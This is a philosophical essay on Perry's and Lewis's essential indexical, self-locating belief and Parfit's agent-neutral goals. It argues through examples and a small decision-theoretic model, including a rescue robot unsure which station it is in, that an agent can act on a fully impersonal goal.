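# The essential indexical and whether an agent can act on a fully agent-neutral goal

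## Self-locating beliefs and agent-neutral goals

An indexical is a word, such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who says it, when and where. It is an *essential indexical* when no name or description can replace it without spoiling the explanation of what somebody did. The modern discussion starts from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) and David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), which both drew on earlier work by Hector-Neri Castañeda. Perry and Lewis argued that someone could know any amount about the world in impersonal terms and still not know who she is, where she is or what time it is. Beliefs about those matters are *self-locating beliefs*, and Perry held that people's actions often make no sense without them.

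Moral philosophers call a goal *agent-neutral* if it is the same for everyone and *agent-relative* if it differs from person to person. If you and I both want there to be less coercion in the world, we share a goal. If each of us instead wants not to coerce anyone himself, we have different goals, and you could achieve yours while I fail to achieve mine. Utilitarians, among others, hold that everyone has the same ultimate aim, and they assume that people can act on it.

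The two ideas seem to conflict. If action always involves a thought about oneself, it is not obvious that anyone can act on a goal that is not partly about herself.

### The shopper and the professor

Perry begins with a story about himself. He is pushing a cart around a supermarket, following a trail of spilled sugar up one side of a tall counter and down the other, to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him about the mess. The trail gets thicker with every lap, but he never catches up. Then he sees that the torn sack is in his own cart, so he stops walking and straightens the sack.

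A change in John Perry's beliefs explains the change in what he did. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He then came to believe what he would put as "I am making a mess". If "I" is just a handy way for John Perry to refer to John Perry, his name should do as well, and we can test this by putting the name in place of "I".

"I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" seems to explain why Perry stopped and looked in his cart. "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" would not explain it unless he also believed "I am de Gaulle". His stopping would then make sense, although we would think him mad. The John Perry version needs the same kind of further belief, "I am John Perry", and we fail to notice this only because we assume that people know their own names. Replacing "I" with a name therefore still leaves an "I" in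 a second belief that the explanation needs.

The missing belief is real, and a person can lack it while believing that John Perry is making a mess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out that if Perry had forgotten his name, he could set off round the counter looking for John Perry. Every other customer in the shop could also believe that John Perry is making a mess without looking into a cart.

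Replacing "I" with a description works no better than replacing it with a name. If Perry thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, the belief that this philosopher is making a mess will lead him to stop only if he also believes "I am that philosopher", which brings back the indexical. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved, and be in an A & P rather than a Safeway. The description would then not fit him, and the belief that the bearded philosopher is making a mess would be false. His belief that he himself is making a mess would still be true, so the two cannot be the same belief.

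Perry uses an example with mirrors to answer the objection that names and descriptions don't matter, and that all that matters is which man the belief is about. Mirrors at each end of the counter show the shopper a reflection of a reflection of himself, which he takes for somebody in the next aisle. He points and says "he is making a mess". His belief is true and about the right man, but it makes him walk faster to catch the other shopper he thinks he sees.

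The same problem arises with beliefs about time. In Perry's example, a professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office. Then he gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why he moved when he did, because he had held it all morning without moving. He moved because he came to believe that the meeting starts *now*. His belief about noon explains his leaving only if we assume that he also believed it was noon. If he had thought it was five in the afternoon and the meeting was over, the belief about noon would have given him no reason to set off.

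It does not help either to let the truth of what is believed vary with the person and the time, so that "my meeting starts now" is true for this professor at noon and false for him at eleven. Perry imagines that the professor works on indexicals and has written that sentence on his blackboard. For hours the professor has believed that it is true for him at noon. When noon arrives, he still believes this, but he stays in his chair because he has not noticed that it is now noon.

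Perry's 1977 example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the point about action most clearly. A bear attacks a hiker, John, while his fellow hiker David looks on. They agree on every relevant impersonal fact, including that the bear is attacking John and not David. John curls into a ball, and David runs for help. If their beliefs explain why they act differently, they must differ in a belief that one of them would express with "I" and the other would not.

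Perry is fairly careful about what these cases establish. He says that replacing the indexical either destroys the explanation of why a particular agent did a particular thing or requires extra assumptions to keep it. Concluding that *every* action depends on a self-locating belief is a larger step, and philosophers have disputed that step more than the supermarket case.

### The two gods

Lewis approached the question through knowledge rather than action. He defined a *proposition* as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way everything could be. On this view, to believe a proposition is to narrow down which world one lives in. Someone who knew exactly which world she lived in would therefore know every true proposition.

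Lewis imagines two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows everything about both gods except which of them he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. If the god on the tallest mountain found out that he was that god, he would know more than he does now. But he already knows every true proposition, so what he would learn is not a proposition in Lewis's sense.

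Haecceitists can resist this argument. They think that which individual is which is a further fact about a world, beyond what everything in it is like. They can therefore say that there is a second world just like the first except that the gods have changed places, and that the ignorant god is missing a proposition after all, because he does not know which of the two worlds is his. Lewis replies that even if we grant the second world and let the god know he is not in it, he still does not know which of the two mountains in the first world he is on. He knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he cannot tell that his sentence expresses it, because that depends on which god is speaking.

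Lewis's example of the gods is so strange that readers may reasonably wonder how far to trust their intuitions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that arguments from ignorance tend to need such set-ups, because ordinary people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, and the ignorance is not pure until every such description is removed. The examples of the bear and the professor do not need such a set-up. The example of the gods also shows little about action, because Lewis uses it to make a point about knowledge and does not ask how a god who is unsure whether he throws manna or thunderbolts can throw either.

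He gives another example, this time about action, using Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either on an upper floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or low in the stacks of Widener, at Harvard, where it is up. He has read that there is a lost amnesiac in each library. He cannot find out which way to go by reading more about the world, because both possibilities are places in the same world.

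### De dicto, de se and centred worlds

Lewis drew his terms from these examples. A *de dicto* attitude has a proposition as its object, something true or false of a world no matter who holds the attitude. A *de se* attitude is about oneself as oneself. When Perry points at the man in the mirror without recognizing himself, his belief is about Perry but is not de se. He has a de se belief when he says "I am making a mess". In Lewis's analysis, to have a de se belief is to ascribe a property to oneself. The god on the tallest mountain lacks such a belief about his location because he has not ascribed to himself the property of living there, although he has it.

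Lewis then made a bolder claim, that de dicto belief is a special case of de se belief. He says that someone who believes a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in a given world has this property or no one does. By contrast, one inhabitant of a world can have the property of living on the tallest mountain while another lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls properties of the first kind "boring" and those of the second kind "interesting". Only ascribing an interesting property to yourself locates you within a world. Lewis treated desire the same way as belief.

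A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, written ⟨w, t, i⟩. Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who thought about a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on its roof and one in the dog's jaws. We can't say whether our cat wants or fears such a world until we say which of the two it is. Marking each cat in turn gives two centred worlds, and our cat wants the one centred on the cat on the roof and fears the one centred on the cat in the dog's jaws.

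In the gods' case, let w be their world, t the time, m the manna-thrower and c the god on the coldest mountain. Each god has ruled out every world but w. His ignorance consists in not having ruled out either of two centred worlds, ⟨w, t, m⟩ and ⟨w, t, c⟩. The professor's case has the same form, except that the unknown is the time. He knows which world he is in and who he is, but not whether he is at ⟨w, noon, professor⟩ or ⟨w, eleven, professor⟩.

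We can also use centred worlds to distinguish de dicto from irreducibly de se belief. Each belief picks out the set of centred worlds at which it is true. A belief is de dicto if, within each world, it is true at every centre or at none. If it is true at some centres in a world but not at others, it is irreducibly de se, and no proposition can capture it.

None of this makes impersonal knowledge defective. Lewis compares it to a map that shows the countryside accurately but has no dot marking the map's own location.

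### Common aims and separate aims

Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to sort moral theories. A theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims. Consequentialism is agent-neutral because its central claim is that there is one ultimate moral aim, that outcomes be as good as possible. If deception and coercion make outcomes worse, then everyone has the aim that there be less of them, no matter who would otherwise deceive or coerce.

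Parfit thinks most people's moral views are agent-relative, meaning that they give different people different aims. On these views, each of us should aim not to coerce others *himself*. Because each person's aim concerns his own conduct, it would be wrong for me to coerce someone even if doing so would reduce coercion overall. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is also agent-relative, but an agent-relative aim need not be selfish, as the aim of never coercing anyone shows.

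The difference affects what people do. In Parfit's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects are questioned separately about a joint crime. If both confess, they get ten years each, and if both stay silent, they get two years each. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets twelve. Each saves himself two years by confessing, whatever the other does. So if each follows the rule "do what is best for me", both confess and serve ten years instead of two. If both instead want to minimize the total number of years served, silence is better whatever the other does, because it reduces the total from twelve to four if the other is silent and from twenty to twelve if he confesses. The two selfish suspects would state their goal in the same words, but they want different outcomes because "me" refers to a different person for each of them.

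Parfit designed his test for theories, but it applies to a single goal with little change. "Goal" here means a *final* goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. The test is whether a second agent given the same goal would want the same outcome as the first. An *indexical* goal is one that we can state only with "I", "me" or "my", like the selfish suspects' goal, and agents who share it may want different outcomes. Whether an *impersonal* goal is satisfied depends only on how the world is, not on which individual the agent is. An impersonal goal can still mention particular people. "That John Perry be happy" is a goal that his friends and strangers could all have, and they would all want the same outcome. "That I be happy" is indexical, even though, when Perry has it, it is satisfied exactly when "That John Perry be happy" is.

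There is little dispute about the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* classes egoism as agent-relative and utilitarianism as agent-neutral, as Parfit would. But it sets out several rival definitions of the distinction, which do not always classify cases the same way.

### The argument

We can now state the worry as an argument in four lines.

1. To act on a goal, an agent needs a self-locating belief.
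2. So every goal that an agent acts on has a first-person element.
3. A goal with a first-person element is agent-relative.
4. So no goal that an agent acts on is agent-neutral.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3. Line 2 does not follow from line 1 alone, because line 1 is about beliefs and line 2 is about goals. The inference needs another premise that connects the two. The main positions differ over which step of the argument to reject.

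Some philosophers reject line 1, the claim that all action requires first-person thought. The best-known are Cappelen and Dever (2017). Their *Action Without the First Person Perspective* describes François, who ducks under a table because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. They call an explanation like this, with no first-person belief or desire, an *impersonal action rationalization*, and they hold that it can be complete. Because line 1 covers all action, one complete explanation of this kind would refute it, even if Perry's shopper did need an "I"-thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* puts Millikan and Magidor on the same side, and lists Bermúdez, Ninan, Torre and Morgan among the defenders of some version of the requirement.

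Others accept line 1 and reject line 2. They say that the first-person element belongs to the agent's beliefs, where Perry found it, and that the goal can be fully impersonal. On this view, an agent needs to know who and where she is to serve the goal, but the goal itself does not refer to her. Perry's own solution is a natural starting point for them. It places the indexical in the state of believing rather than in what is believed.

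Line 2 has supporters who do not rely on line 1 alone. Lewis would accept a version of it because he thinks that desires, like beliefs, are always attitudes to properties of oneself. Babb and Gjelsvik, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, instead argue that practical reasoning is about what one will do oneself, and that the intention it ends in must therefore be first-personal.

One can also accept lines 1 and 2 and reject line 3. Suppose, following Lewis, that to want less coercion is to want to live in a world with less coercion. A full statement of that desire may include the word "I", but the desired property is a boring one, meaning that either everyone in a world has it or no one does. Two people in the same world who both want it want the same thing, and by Parfit's test they have a common aim. Whether this makes the aim agent-neutral depends on how one defines the term.

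Finally, one could accept all three premises and the conclusion. People could then endorse the consequentialist's single aim but never act on it as it stands, because each person would be acting on a version that refers to herself. This would not make everyone selfish, since an agent-relative goal can be entirely generous.

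## Keeping the first person in beliefs and out of goals

Suppose the two hikers in Perry's bear example, John and David, both want John to survive and care about nothing else. John would still curl into a ball and David would still run for help, because that is what each can do for John from his position. They act differently only because they believe different things about which hiker they are. Their goal is impersonal, because whether John survives does not depend on which of them wants it.

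Philosophers who reject line 2 of the argument think that an agent can act on an impersonal goal in just this way. Her beliefs cover who and where she is, and her goal covers only how the world should be. Perry's cases give us good reason to think that the explanation of an action needs an "I" somewhere. They don't give us reason to think that it needs one in the desire as well as in the belief. We could write out the shopper's reasoning like this:

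1. Desire: that sugar stop spilling on the floor.
2. Belief: I am the shopper with the torn sack.
3. Belief: if I straighten the sack in my cart, sugar will stop spilling on the floor.

So he straightens the sack. The "I" that Perry insists on is in the two beliefs. Adding "I want to be the one who stops it" to the desire would not explain anything more about what he did.

The claim is only that goals *can* be impersonal, since some plainly are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Both favour the worlds in which A leads and B follows, so listing those worlds would not distinguish their desires. But we could not tell that A's goal is indexical just by watching him walk in front, because he would do the same if he wanted A to lead and knew that he was A. To find out, we would have to change his belief about who he is. If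 he came to think that he was B and still pushed to the front, then he wanted to lead, but if he dropped back, then he wanted A to lead, which is an impersonal goal.

### Belief states and what people believe

Perry's solution to his own puzzle fits this division well. He separates the *belief state* a person is in from *what she believes* by being in it. He asks us to consider all the good-hearted people who have ever noticed sugar on a supermarket floor and been ready to say "I am making a mess". They don't all believe the same thing, because each believes of a different person that he or she is making a mess. But they share a belief state, and "given normal desires" that state leads each of them to check his own cart.

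People can also believe the same thing by being in different states. A professor who keeps track of the time goes from thinking "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" and then to "the meeting has begun". All along he believes of noon that it is when the meeting begins, but he believes it in different ways, which lead him first to prepare, then to move, and then to apologize. If he lost track of the time, his states would not adjust. Perry says this happened to Rip Van Winkle, who woke after twenty years in the same belief states he had fallen asleep in. He therefore had new and mostly false beliefs, such as that he was a young man.

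On Perry's account, the other shoppers can share his belief that John Perry is making a mess, and they can also share the state he would express with "I am making a mess". But they can't hold that belief by being in that state, because the state would give each of them a belief about themselves. Perry thinks the state is what matters when we explain action. His account doesn't require facts that only one person can grasp.

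The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a belief state as a function from a person's circumstances to the proposition she believes. If Perry is in the "I am making a mess" state, he believes that Perry is making a mess, and if you are in it, you believe that you are. For some states the function is constant. Everyone in the "John Perry is making a mess" state believes the same proposition.

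Perry drew this distinction for beliefs, but we can sort desires in the same way. People who would say "let me lead" each want something different, while people who would say "let there be less coercion" all want the same thing. An impersonal goal is a desire state of the second kind, a constant one. An agent can combine a constant desire state with belief states that are not constant, and Perry's account gives no reason why the two must match.

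His examples also depend on the desire staying fixed. Besides the shopper and the professor, he describes a guidebook author who is lost in the Desolation Wilderness, the area his book covers. The author wants to get out and knows the best route from Gilmore Lake, but he stands still because he can't tell whether the lake beside him is Gilmore Lake or one of two others. When he comes to believe "that is Gilmore Lake", he sets off up the trail. He wanted to get out the whole time, so his desire can't explain why he began to walk when he did.

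A desire that stays the same from start to finish isn't necessarily impersonal, because it can still be about the person who has it. The author wants to get *himself* out of the wilderness, and the professor wants to be at the meeting himself. Perry's examples therefore leave room for impersonal goals without providing clear cases of them. For a clear case, suppose that the author has found a lost child's camp, that all he wants is for rescuers to learn where it is, and that the nearest telephone is at the end of the same trail. He still has to work out which lake he is standing beside, and he will set off at the same moment and for the same reason as before. The explanation works just as well when his desire is about the child instead of himself.

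The shopper comes closest to having an impersonal desire in Perry's own version. He went looking for the shopper with the torn sack before he knew that he was that shopper. A wish that somebody deal with the mess explains both why he went looking and why he stopped. Perhaps he then felt embarrassed and formed a new desire about his own conduct, but we don't need that desire to explain why he straightened the sack.

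### Nagel's personal premise

Thomas Nagel had already divided practical judgements along similar lines in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970; Spanish translation, *La posibilidad del altruismo*, 2020). He wanted to show that altruism is a requirement of reason, not a feeling. He thought it depends on recognizing that other people are real and on being able to see ourselves as merely one individual among many.

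The philosopher Adrian Piper explains how Nagel divides a personal judgement into two parts. If she judges "I need a laptop", this implies an impersonal judgement, "Piper needs a laptop", and what Nagel calls a *basic personal premise*, "I am Piper". In his discussion of prudence, Nagel similarly divides a tensed judgement into a tenseless one and a statement of how the time in question relates to the present. We could divide "the meeting starts now" into "the meeting starts at noon" and "it is now noon". Nagel's personal premise is a self-locating belief, and everything else in the judgement is impersonal.

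He then asks which part moves us to act. In one of his examples, a man is about to step on the gouty toes of somebody called T. N. If T. N. thinks "I have a reason to move my foot", he will be inclined to move it. His thought divides into "T. N. has a reason to move his foot" and "I am T. N." Nagel argued that the first part, an impersonal judgement, must itself be able to motivate, rather than being just a description while the second part supplies all the motivation.

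In *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal at Boston College, Thomas (2026) sets out Nagel's argument as Nicholas Sturgeon reconstructed it in 1974. When I move from the impersonal standpoint to my own, I conceive of the world differently, but I don't take the facts to be different. So whatever I judge about myself in the first person, I should be able to judge about the person I am without mentioning that he is me. If my first-person judgement moves me and the impersonal one does not, I am not making the same practical judgement from both standpoints. Nagel calls this split "dissociation" and thinks it commits me to a kind of solipsism, because I would be treating some truths about myself as impossible to state impersonally.

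In 1970 Nagel used "objective" and "subjective" for what he later called agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a reason as subjective if its general statement contains a "free-agent variable", a term that stands for whoever has the reason. For example, "Everyone has a reason to promote *her own* happiness" contains one, but "Everyone has a reason to promote anyone's happiness" does not. Nagel thought that subjective reasons lose their power to motivate when we leave out who we are, and he drew the strong conclusion that only objective reasons are acceptable.

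According to Thomas, Sturgeon's reply to Nagel was decisive. A baseball player may believe that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. If he also believes that he is that runner, he may well be moved to run, even if he thinks the reason is merely subjective. To deny that the judgement can move him when he takes the impersonal standpoint, Nagel must forbid him to use his belief about who he is. Sturgeon argues that Nagel also needs to assume that a judgement moves someone only if it is, or leads him to, a judgement of the form "I have reason to promote such-and-such". Together, this restriction and this assumption imply that no impersonal judgement can move anyone, even a judgement about objective reasons.

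Sturgeon's objection does much less damage to the division of labour than to Nagel's argument. Nagel had to show that every acceptable reason is objective, whereas a defender of the division has to show only that someone can act on an impersonal goal. She can even accept that motivation always requires a judgement of the form "I have reason to promote such-and-such". The "I" refers to the person who has the reason, but what she has reason to promote can still be impersonal, such as there being less pain in the world. The runner needs to know that he is the one on first base before he can conclude that he has a reason to run. But if everyone has a reason to reduce pain, a woman who has forgotten who she is can still conclude that she has one.

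Nagel gave up the strong conclusion in a postscript dated March 1978. He says there that his argument instead establishes that there are objective reasons corresponding to all the subjective ones, which may keep some independent force. He still thinks we must avoid a radical split between the personal and impersonal standpoints, but no longer thinks this requires subordinating the first completely to the second. For example, I might recognize that anyone has a reason to want my pain to stop, and still have a further reason to stop it because it is mine. This system is more complicated, but Nagel thinks it can still explain how altruism is possible.

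Nagel later moved further from his original view. He argued that someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, but that other people have little or no reason to care whether he does. Anybody has a reason, though, to want a person's bad headache to stop. On this later view, some agent-relative reasons have no agent-neutral counterpart of much weight. This is compatible with people acting on the agent-neutral reasons that remain. If I want a stranger's headache to stop, I can judge that somebody near him should give him an aspirin, add the premise that I am near him, and give him one.

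Thomas offers a new argument for the conclusion that Nagel abandoned. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about everyone's experience and controls one person's body, assigned at random. The observer needs to know what this body can do. If it found that it could wiggle A's toes, it could infer that it was controlling A, but this would give it no reason to favour A's happiness over B's. Thomas concludes that self-locating information is essential to agency because it fixes which acts are open to us, but that it cannot generate reasons.

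The division of labour needs the first half of that conclusion, but the second half is much harder to accept. Thomas defends it by saying that "I am A" is not information for anyone who already knows all the facts about A, including what it is like for A to feel that he is A. Lewis's gods seem to be a counterexample, since each of them knows all such facts and still does not know which god he is. An egoist can also accept Thomas's point about information and deny that it matters. He cares about his own happiness because it is his, and he never claimed that an impersonal observer could detect anything special about it. Defenders of the division do not have to refute him, because they do not have to show that everyone's goals are impersonal.

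### Credence over individuals, value over worlds

We can make the division exact with a small change to standard decision theory, which assigns each possible world a probability and a value. Lewis remarked in his 1979 paper that if we treat all attitudes as de se, we need only replace the worlds with centred worlds and can leave the rest of the theory as it was. Both probabilities and values then attach to centred worlds. For an agent with an impersonal goal, we attach only the probabilities to centred worlds and leave the values attached to worlds.

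Let C(w, i) be the agent's *credence* that she is individual i in world w, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Her credences over all the centred worlds add up to 1. (We could mark the time as well, as Lewis does, but one choice at a known time doesn't require it.) Let V(w) be the value that she gives to world w. Finally, let o(w, i, a) be the outcome if i does act a in w, where w covers how things stand before the choice. The outcome is itself a complete world. The expected value of doing a is then:

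EV(a) = Σ C(w, i) × V(o(w, i, a))

The sum runs over every centred world she has not ruled out. For each one, she asks how good the outcome would be if the person at its centre did a. She then weights the answer by how likely she thinks it is that she is that person.

In this formula, the individual i affects the agent's credence, because she may be unsure who she is, and the outcome, because what happens often depends on who acts. But V gives a completely specified outcome the same number whichever person in it the agent is. One of Lewis's gods would have values of this form if he did not care which of the two he was. An agent could use V to favour John Perry, but not to favour *herself*, whoever she is.

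An indexical goal instead needs a value function V(w, i), which can assign different numbers to the same world at different centres. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma outcome in which one suspect goes free and the other serves twelve years. A selfish suspect values that outcome highly if he goes free, and not at all if he serves the twelve years. A suspect who wants to minimize the total number of years served gives it the same value either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that values can be self-locating just as easily as beliefs can, so the model with V(w) is a special case. A coherent special case is enough to reject line 2.

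### The rescue robot

Suppose two rescue stations, A and B, each have a robot inside. One of the robots has just restarted. It knows the layout of both stations and everything else that matters, except which station it is in. It also knows that the other robot will stay idle, so the outcome depends only on what it does itself. Opening the door at station A will save ten people, while opening the door at station B will cause two deaths. The restarted robot's goal is that as many people as possible survive.

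We can set the value of leaving both doors shut at 0 and count one unit for each life. Let p be the robot's credence that it is at station A, so that its credence in being at B is 1 − p. Then:

EV(open) = 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

EV(keep shut) = 0

The robot should open the door if 12p − 2 is greater than 0, that is, if p is greater than 1/6. If it thinks the two stations are equally likely, opening has an expected value of four lives. If it gives station A only one chance in ten, opening has an expected value of −0.8, and it should keep the door shut. If it then sees a sign on the wall that raises p to nine in ten, the expected value of opening rises to 8.8, and it should open the door.

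The robot's goal stays the same. Before and after it sees the sign, it counts the outcome with ten people saved as 10 and the outcome with two people lost as −2. It also learns nothing new about the stations from the sign. Like Lewis's gods, it already knew which world it was in, but not which of two centres in that world was its own. A change in its self-locating belief was enough to change what it should do.

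The robot would also have a good reason to look for a sign. With p at one half, it will open the door and can expect to save four lives on balance. If it could find out where it was before choosing, it would open the door at A and keep it shut at B, and it could expect to save five, one more than without the information. So a robot that cares only about how many people survive can come to want something that we have to state with "I", namely "that I find out where I am". But this want is instrumental, because the robot has it only as a way to save lives. Many of our own first-person wants may be like this. A doctor, for example, may want to get to the hospital in time only for the patient's sake.

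So far the robot would have behaved the same way if its goal had been "that *I* save as many people as possible", because the other robot was idle and every life depended on this one. To tell the two goals apart, suppose the robot knows it is at station A and there is only enough power to open one door. It can use the power to save ten people itself, or send it to station B, where the other robot can save eleven. If its values have the form V(w), it will send the power to B. If its goal is to save as many people as possible *itself*, it will keep the power and save ten. Leaving i out of V can therefore change what an agent does.

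The formula applies to one choice at one time, and it doesn't settle how the robot's credences should change as time passes. That question turned out to be harder than Lewis's "very little" suggests. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for updating credences, someone who becomes certain of something stays certain of it forever. But a professor can be certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon, and half an hour later he should no longer believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several proposals for amending the rule. It adds that decision theorists usually assume that values do not change over time, and that if we allow self-locating values, we may need rules for updating those too. Impersonal values don't create this second problem. The robot has to keep track of who it is and what time it is, but the passing of time gives it no reason to revise how good it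 would be for ten people to survive. This makes the model simpler, but it doesn't prove that our own values are impersonal.

### From ranking an act to doing it

The formula ranks acts, but ranking an act highest doesn't make the agent perform it. The robot could work out that opening the door has the highest expected value and still stand there, and nothing in its credences or values would rule this out. So the model assumes an agent who is already disposed to carry out whichever act she ranks highest. A critic can raise a serious objection to this assumption. To get from "opening the door would be best" to opening it, the critic can say, the robot has to want *itself* to do what is best, and we can state that want only with "I". On this view, V looked impersonal only because the model left out one of the agent's goals.

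The best reply is to agree that the agent needs the disposition but deny that it is a goal. A final goal affects how good the agent takes outcomes to be. If the robot had the further final goal "that I do what is best", it would prefer some outcomes to others even when the same people survived in both. Suppose an automatic door is about to save the ten people at station A, and the robot could safely jam it and then save the same ten people itself. A robot with the further goal would have some reason to jam the door, since it would then get to perform a rescue. A robot that wants people to survive, and is merely disposed to do what it ranks highest, has no goal about itself and so would have no reason to jam the door.

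Adding the further goal would not remove the gap that the critic points to, either. A robot that wants itself to do what is best could also do nothing, because it would still have to be disposed to act on *that* want. If every such disposition required another goal behind it, the robot would need an endless series of goals before it could move. Some disposition has to operate without a goal behind it, and there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't be the first one. Selfish agents need the same disposition to act on their selfish goals, so it can't be what makes a goal selfish or agent-relative.

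It may still seem mysterious how the right body moves if the agent doesn't specify whose body should move. Perry's account of perception and action in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) helps explain this, although he is not discussing goals. When he sits in a bar and sees a full mug of beer, he learns something about himself, namely that there is a mug in front of him. He then reaches out, picks it up and drinks. Perry denies that this requires an inner word or idea for "I". Because of how human bodies are built, what he sees is normally what is in front of *him*, and the arm he extends is his own. Anyone with arms, hands and lips can use the same movements to drink a different beer. He also says that readers misunderstood him if they thought he was arguing for a mental indexical in 1979.

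The robot's door works the same way. When the robot issues the command to open, the door of its own station opens because its wires run there. It doesn't have to specify which robot it means. But to decide whether to issue the command, it needs a belief about which station it is in.

A critic might insist that a standing disposition to do what one ranks highest is already a first-person element in one's goals. If we use "goal" in that way, line 2 of the argument is true but line 3 is false, because two robots with this disposition and the same V would still favour the same outcome in every case, and so would have a common aim by Parfit's test. To save the argument, the critic needs something that has its own content, as an intention does, and whose content has to mention the agent.

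## Whether every desire is a desire about oneself

A critic could use Lewis's theory of desire to argue that every goal involves the agent. On that theory, a robot that wants ten people to survive wants itself to have the property of being in a world where they survive. If every desire is a desire to have some property oneself, every goal seems to be first-personal, and line 2 of the argument follows without any premise about action.

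Lewis wanted all attitudes to have the same kind of object because beliefs and desires combine to cause what people do, and it is hard to describe how they combine if one is directed at a proposition and another at a cat. Most philosophers solved this by taking the object of every attitude to be a proposition. Lewis used properties instead. He argued that a property can serve as the object of an attitude wherever a proposition can, and also in some cases where no proposition can.

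### Trading propositions for properties

Lewis counts any set of possible individuals as a property. Being red-haired is the set of all red-haired individuals in all possible worlds. Living in a world where a certain glue dissolves in acetone is the set of all inhabitants of such worlds. Every proposition, understood as a set of worlds, has a corresponding property of this second kind, and no two propositions share one. Two propositions that differed only by an empty world would share a property, so Lewis rules out empty worlds by counting each world as one of its own inhabitants.

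We can therefore redescribe a wish that the glue dissolve in acetone as a wish to live in a world where it does. Lewis says the claim behind this redescription is "not very bold", because the redescription neither loses nor adds information. If he is right, someone who knows which proposition a person wants to be true learns nothing more about her by hearing which property she wants to have.

The other claim, that a proposition sometimes cannot serve as the object of a desire, needs examples. People want to be healthy, wealthy and wise, or to visit Swindon, and Lewis wanted not to read admissions folders. Some inhabitants of our world have these properties and others lack them. But everyone who wants such a property may really want some proposition to be true. To show otherwise, Lewis returns to the amnesiac Lingens, who must go down to get out if he is at Stanford and up if he is at Widener.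 Each library has a lost amnesiac who could go down or up, so there are four kinds of world. For all Lingens knows, he could be either man in any of them, which makes eight possibilities.

| What the two amnesiacs do | If Lingens is at Stanford | If Lingens is at Widener | How many get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad | 1 |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | Good | Good | 2 |
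| Stanford man up, Widener man down | Bad | Bad | 0 |
| Both go up | Bad | Good | 1 |

The verdicts "good" and "bad" are Lewis's, and they depend on Lingens wanting to find his own way out. In the top row, the good case and the bad case are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, so Lingens can't like or dislike that world as such. He likes what happens to one man in it and dislikes what happens to the other.

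The last column is an addition to Lewis's table. It shows how Lingens would value the same worlds if he wanted as many amnesiacs as possible to get out. He would then give each row a single value, whichever man he was. He would still need to work out where he was, because going down gets someone out only if he is at Stanford. If he takes the other man's choice to be independent of his own, he would go down in exactly the cases where the selfish Lingens would, namely when he thinks Stanford is the more likely place. Lewis's example shows that wanting to get *oneself* out is not a desire for any proposition, but another man with the same beliefs could take the same stairs because he wanted a proposition to be true.

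Lewis next supposes that he might want to be a poached egg, an ordinary one that doesn't walk or talk. He thinks there is no possible world in which he is one. If the object of his desire were a proposition, it would have to be the one true in no world, and it is hard to see how he could want that while recognizing it for what it is. But being a poached egg is a property that many eggs have.

He also describes a desire about time. As he writes, he knows that he will finish the year's graduate admissions next Wednesday evening, go home, sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over", a remark he takes from the philosopher Arthur Prior. He wants to be *located* after the end of admissions, and on Wednesday evening he will be pleased that he is. He will not be pleased that he lives in a world where admissions end on that date, because he already knows this as he writes and it gives him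 no relief.

These examples are good evidence that *some* desires are about oneself and that no proposition captures them, but they don't support the claim that all desires are like this. That claim depends entirely on replacing propositions with properties as the contents of desires.

### Desires that divide a world

The objects of desire, like the objects of belief, can be boring or interesting properties. A property is boring if, in any given world, either everyone has it or no one does, and a desire for such a property is *trivially* de se. A desire is *irreducibly* de se if it is for an interesting property, which some inhabitants of a world can have while others lack it.

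On Lewis's theory, the desire that there be less coercion is trivially de se, but the desire not to coerce anyone oneself is irreducibly de se, because a single world can contain both people who coerce others and people who don't.

By Parfit's test, people in the same world who share a trivially de se desire have a common aim, while people who share an irreducibly de se desire may not. So anyone who uses Lewis's theory to argue that no goal is agent-neutral has to change the meaning of "first-person element" between lines 2 and 3. Lewis's theory makes line 2 true if the phrase covers trivially de se desires, but line 3 is plausible only if the phrase excludes them.

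Lewis's own argument requires some wants to be satisfied either for everyone in a world or for no one in it. He imagines that his two gods, who know exactly which world is theirs, look it over and find it very good. They want to inhabit that world and no other, so they want every proposition that is true there to be true and every other proposition to be false. But neither cares much which god he is, and each "can take it or leave it" when he considers being the one with the manna.

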